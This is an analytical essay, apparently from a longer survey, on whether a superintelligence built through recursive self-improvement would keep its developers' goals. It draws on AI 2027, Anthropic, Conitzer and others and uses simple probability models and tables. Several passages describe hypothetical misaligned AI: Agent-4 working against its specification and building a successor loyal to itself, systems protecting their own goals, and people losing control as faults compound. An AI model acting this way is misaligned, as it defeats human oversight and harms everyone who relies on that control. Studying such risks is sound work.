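Kokotajlo does not regard this ending as a safe plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, he said it "depicts humanity getting quite lucky". He and his colleagues had assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that might plausibly produce one. The ending therefore shows one way people could recover control, but it is little evidence that a few months of extra research would be enough.

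### How unlikely any one goal is

*AI 2027* gives Agent-4 a specific goal to make the story concrete, not as a confident prediction. In an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the depicted outcome, in which AI systems adopt instrumental goals as final goals. This is compatible with the 50–80% that the three forecasters gave to proxy goals, because that category also includes many other proxies and mixtures in which a proxy is only one of several goals.

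Lifland said the team tried to work out what the AI would want at each point in the story. From the start, the team's median view was that the AI would be misaligned. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well.

Lifland also described what a better forecast would need. Forecasters could take a specific training process, list the goals it could feasibly produce, and estimate how strongly the data, the tests and the developers' corrections select among them. They could then use those estimates to simulate many possible histories, much as they already do for AI capabilities. But nobody knows how to make the estimates, and Lifland thought the rest of the model would be of little use without them.

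The host, Daniel Filan, asked why Agent-4 would succeed at aligning its successor when people had found it so hard. Lifland's main answer was that Agent-4 might put at least a thousand times as much high-quality thinking into the problem. In the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work on it at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment specialists and many copies of Agent-3 whose judgement the specialists cannot trust.

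An AI might also find it easier to preserve its goals than its human developers find it to instil different ones. Training has already produced the AI's goals once, so something similar may produce them again. If the AI changes itself gradually, it could check at every step that nothing important has been lost.

Lifland also mentioned a view on which the developer's identity would hardly matter. If training strongly pushes systems towards wanting power and resources, it might do so whoever runs it, and an AI would get a successor with goals like its own without trying. Filan objected that a successor with the same drive as Agent-4 would want power for itself, not for Agent-4. Lifland agreed that this view could not explain Agent-5's loyalty. The objection is a good one, because we might correctly predict that both systems would seek power and still be wrong to expect them to cooperate.

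Lifland's point about effort also gives some reason for hope. If a thousand times as much research would let an AI align its successor with itself, the same amount might let it align the successor with people, if it sincerely tried.

### Whether faults shrink or grow

In its June 2026 account of AI-led development, Anthropic considered both possibilities and described three futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI systems do most of the development while people set directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors without depending on people. Anthropic thought its evidence pointed to the second.

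Anthropic said the outcome of alignment in the third future was among the things it was least certain about. The models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find solutions people have not found. If they couldn't find any, they might be wise enough to stop. Or the rare faults in today's models might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. Anthropic did not give probabilities for these outcomes.

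Faults may accumulate or diminish over successive generations, depending on whether each generation corrects more than it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in one task out of a thousand. If the rate rises by half with each generation, the tenth successor misbehaves in about 58 tasks per thousand. If the rate halves each time, the tenth successor misbehaves in about one task per million. Both chains start from the same model, so even a very accurate measurement of that model's behaviour would not show which chain people were in.

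They would have to measure the trend, and Anthropic warned that building the necessary tools might not be possible.

A model that halts development because it can't guarantee a safe successor must already care about safety, so this restraint would help most when models are already well aligned. Salib argues that an AI might refuse to build a rival with different goals. This could happen even if the AI didn't care about safety, but it would then be protecting its own goals rather than its developers'.

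### The last alignment work that people do

Some researchers hope to make the better outcome more likely by automating alignment research along with the rest of AI development. Conitzer (2026) objects in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that fully automating it is nearly a contradiction in terms. People would still have to build the first automated alignment researcher, which would be their last alignment work. Once they start the process and step back, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or it isn't.

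Conitzer allows a possible exception for an AI that could simulate human beings faithfully, since it could in a sense keep consulting them. Nobody can currently do this. A less faithful simulation would rely on what the AI had learned about people, which is one of the things its developers had to get right in the first place.

If people contribute nothing further, the conclusion is almost true by definition. The first system may still have faults. It might misunderstand what people want, notice the mistake and build a successor that understands better, but only because its original design made it look for such mistakes. Conitzer's argument therefore allows the first system to be imperfect, as long as whatever corrects its errors is there at the start.

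The argument is weaker if people stay involved, but Conitzer doubts they could do so meaningfully. The process might be too fast, or the decisions too complicated, even if the AI tried to help. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable successor. He also points out that leading models have failed in several new ways in the last two years. He is not sure that anyone clearly foresaw these failures, but people could respond to them because they were still involved.

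In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels:

1. AI becomes a much stronger version of what exists today, and mostly stays in the digital world.
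2. AI also acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories that build robots, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
3. AI understands the world through concepts that people do not have and could not follow.

At the third level, asking people for guidance might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a preference between dinner and a walk, but it doesn't understand what moving to either country would involve.

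This affects any forecast of whether a superintelligence will have its developers' goals. A rule such as "be honest" assumes that a system can put what it knows into words that people understand. At the third level that may be impossible, and a system sincerely trying to obey the rule would have to decide for itself what honesty required. There might then be no clear answer to whether it had kept the goals it was given.

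Conitzer does not know how to show that the second level is more likely than the third. He reads Anthropic's account, in which clinical trials and elections still take as long as they do now, as describing something below the third level and perhaps below the second. Some disagreements about a superintelligence's goals may therefore be disagreements about what kind of system it would be.

### How much the route changes a forecast

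A simple calculation combines beliefs about the route with beliefs about goals. Let *s* be the probability that superintelligence comes mainly from self-improvement, *a* the probability that its goals end up close to the developers' stated ones if people lead its development, and *b* the same probability if AI systems lead it. The overall probability that its goals end up close to the stated ones is (1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *b*.

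Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3. The total is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. If new evidence raises *s* to 0.8, the total falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. The drop of 0.15 is the change in *s* (0.5) multiplied by the difference between *a* and *b* (0.3). If *a* and *b* are equal, the route makes no difference to the total.

| If people lead (*a*) | If AI systems lead (*b*) | Total when *s* = 0.3 | Total when *s* = 0.8 |
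|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.885 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

People with very different expectations can agree that the gap is small. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers lose control of a system's goals by growing it instead of crafting it, so they would presumably put both figures near zero. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours his impression that most people at the AI companies do not think alignment is difficult and expect to deal with problems as they arise. Someone with that view could put both figures near one. Anyone who believes that all sufficiently intelligent minds discover the same morality should also expect the route to matter little.

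The two figures are not independent, because self-improvement starts from a system that people built. Suppose that system has the intended goals with probability *a*. Let *k* be the chance that its successors keep those goals, and *c* the chance that they acquire them if the first system lacked them. The probability that self-improvement leads to the intended goals is then *b* = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*. If *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.4 and *c* is 0, *b* is 0.2, as in the first example. If *k* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, gains balance losses and *b* is 0.5, so both routes give the same probability. If *c* rises to 0.3, *b* is 0.6, and the intended goals are more likely under self-improvement than under deliberate design.

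The forecasts differ mainly in what they imply about *k* and *c*. Both are high in the hopeful version of Anthropic's third future and low in the version where faults compound. In *AI 2027*, *c* depends on how the first system is misaligned. Agent-3 is misaligned but still tries to follow the specification when it trains its successor, so a more capable system like it might succeed. Agent-4 works to prevent the specification from succeeding, and greater ability only makes it better at this.

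A gap between *a* and *b* may also have causes other than who does the research. A company in a close race might automate sooner and test less, so some of the harm that seems to come from self-improvement would come from haste. Requiring the company to use human researchers would not prevent that part of the harm.

Kokotajlo's more recent proposal addresses both haste and self-improvement. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that superintelligence would then arrive in 2040, after about a decade of slower, more open development in which to solve alignment. AI would still do a lot of work, since only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.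 The plan makes sense only if *a* can be made much higher than *b*, or if the extra time would raise both.

### The forecasts side by side

All these calculations treat superintelligence as one system with one set of goals. Drexler expected many specialised services instead, and Lifland now thinks a close race between companies is more likely than *AI 2027* suggests. He told AXRP that such a race could produce more varied goals, with some systems aligned and others not. Steven Veld's scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) describes a race of this kind. Even *AI 2027* ends with misaligned American and Chinese systems agreeing on a joint successor that serves the goals of both.

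In the table below, content is what a system would pursue, consistency is how well its goals fit together, and stability is whether they would last.

| Route | Content | Consistency | Stability | Who holds or describes this view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People lead, and alignment is fairly easy | Close to what the developers want | No specific prediction | Developers fix problems as they appear | Many AI company staff, according to Kokotajlo |
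| People lead, but training distorts the goals | A mixture that may include the specification, distorted versions of it, reward and proxies | Low, with different goals in different circumstances | Good in familiar situations, poor in new ones | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, about Agent-3 |
| Anyone grows a system by training | Goals that its developers did not choose | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Yudkowsky and Soares |
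| A system rewrites itself by its own standards | Open | High | High, because it protects its goals | Omohundro |
| A misaligned AI designs its successor | Whatever serves the AI that designed it | High, with one overriding goal | High, because the designer is good at alignment | AI Futures Project, in the ending where the race continues |
| People align an AI, which then designs successors | Close to the specification, including its choice of whom to obey | No specific prediction | High, if the first system is trustworthy | AI Futures Project, in the ending where development slows |
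| AI systems build successors and solve alignment | Close to what people intended | No specific prediction | High | Anthropic, as one possibility |
| AI systems build successors and faults compound | Further from what people intended each time | No specific prediction | Low | Anthropic, as another possibility |
| People step back entirely | Depends on the first system, and may be beyond human understanding | No specific prediction | Depends on the first system | Conitzer |
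| Many specialised services improve together | Narrow tasks, with people and institutions setting the direction | No single set of goals | Depends on those institutions | Drexler |
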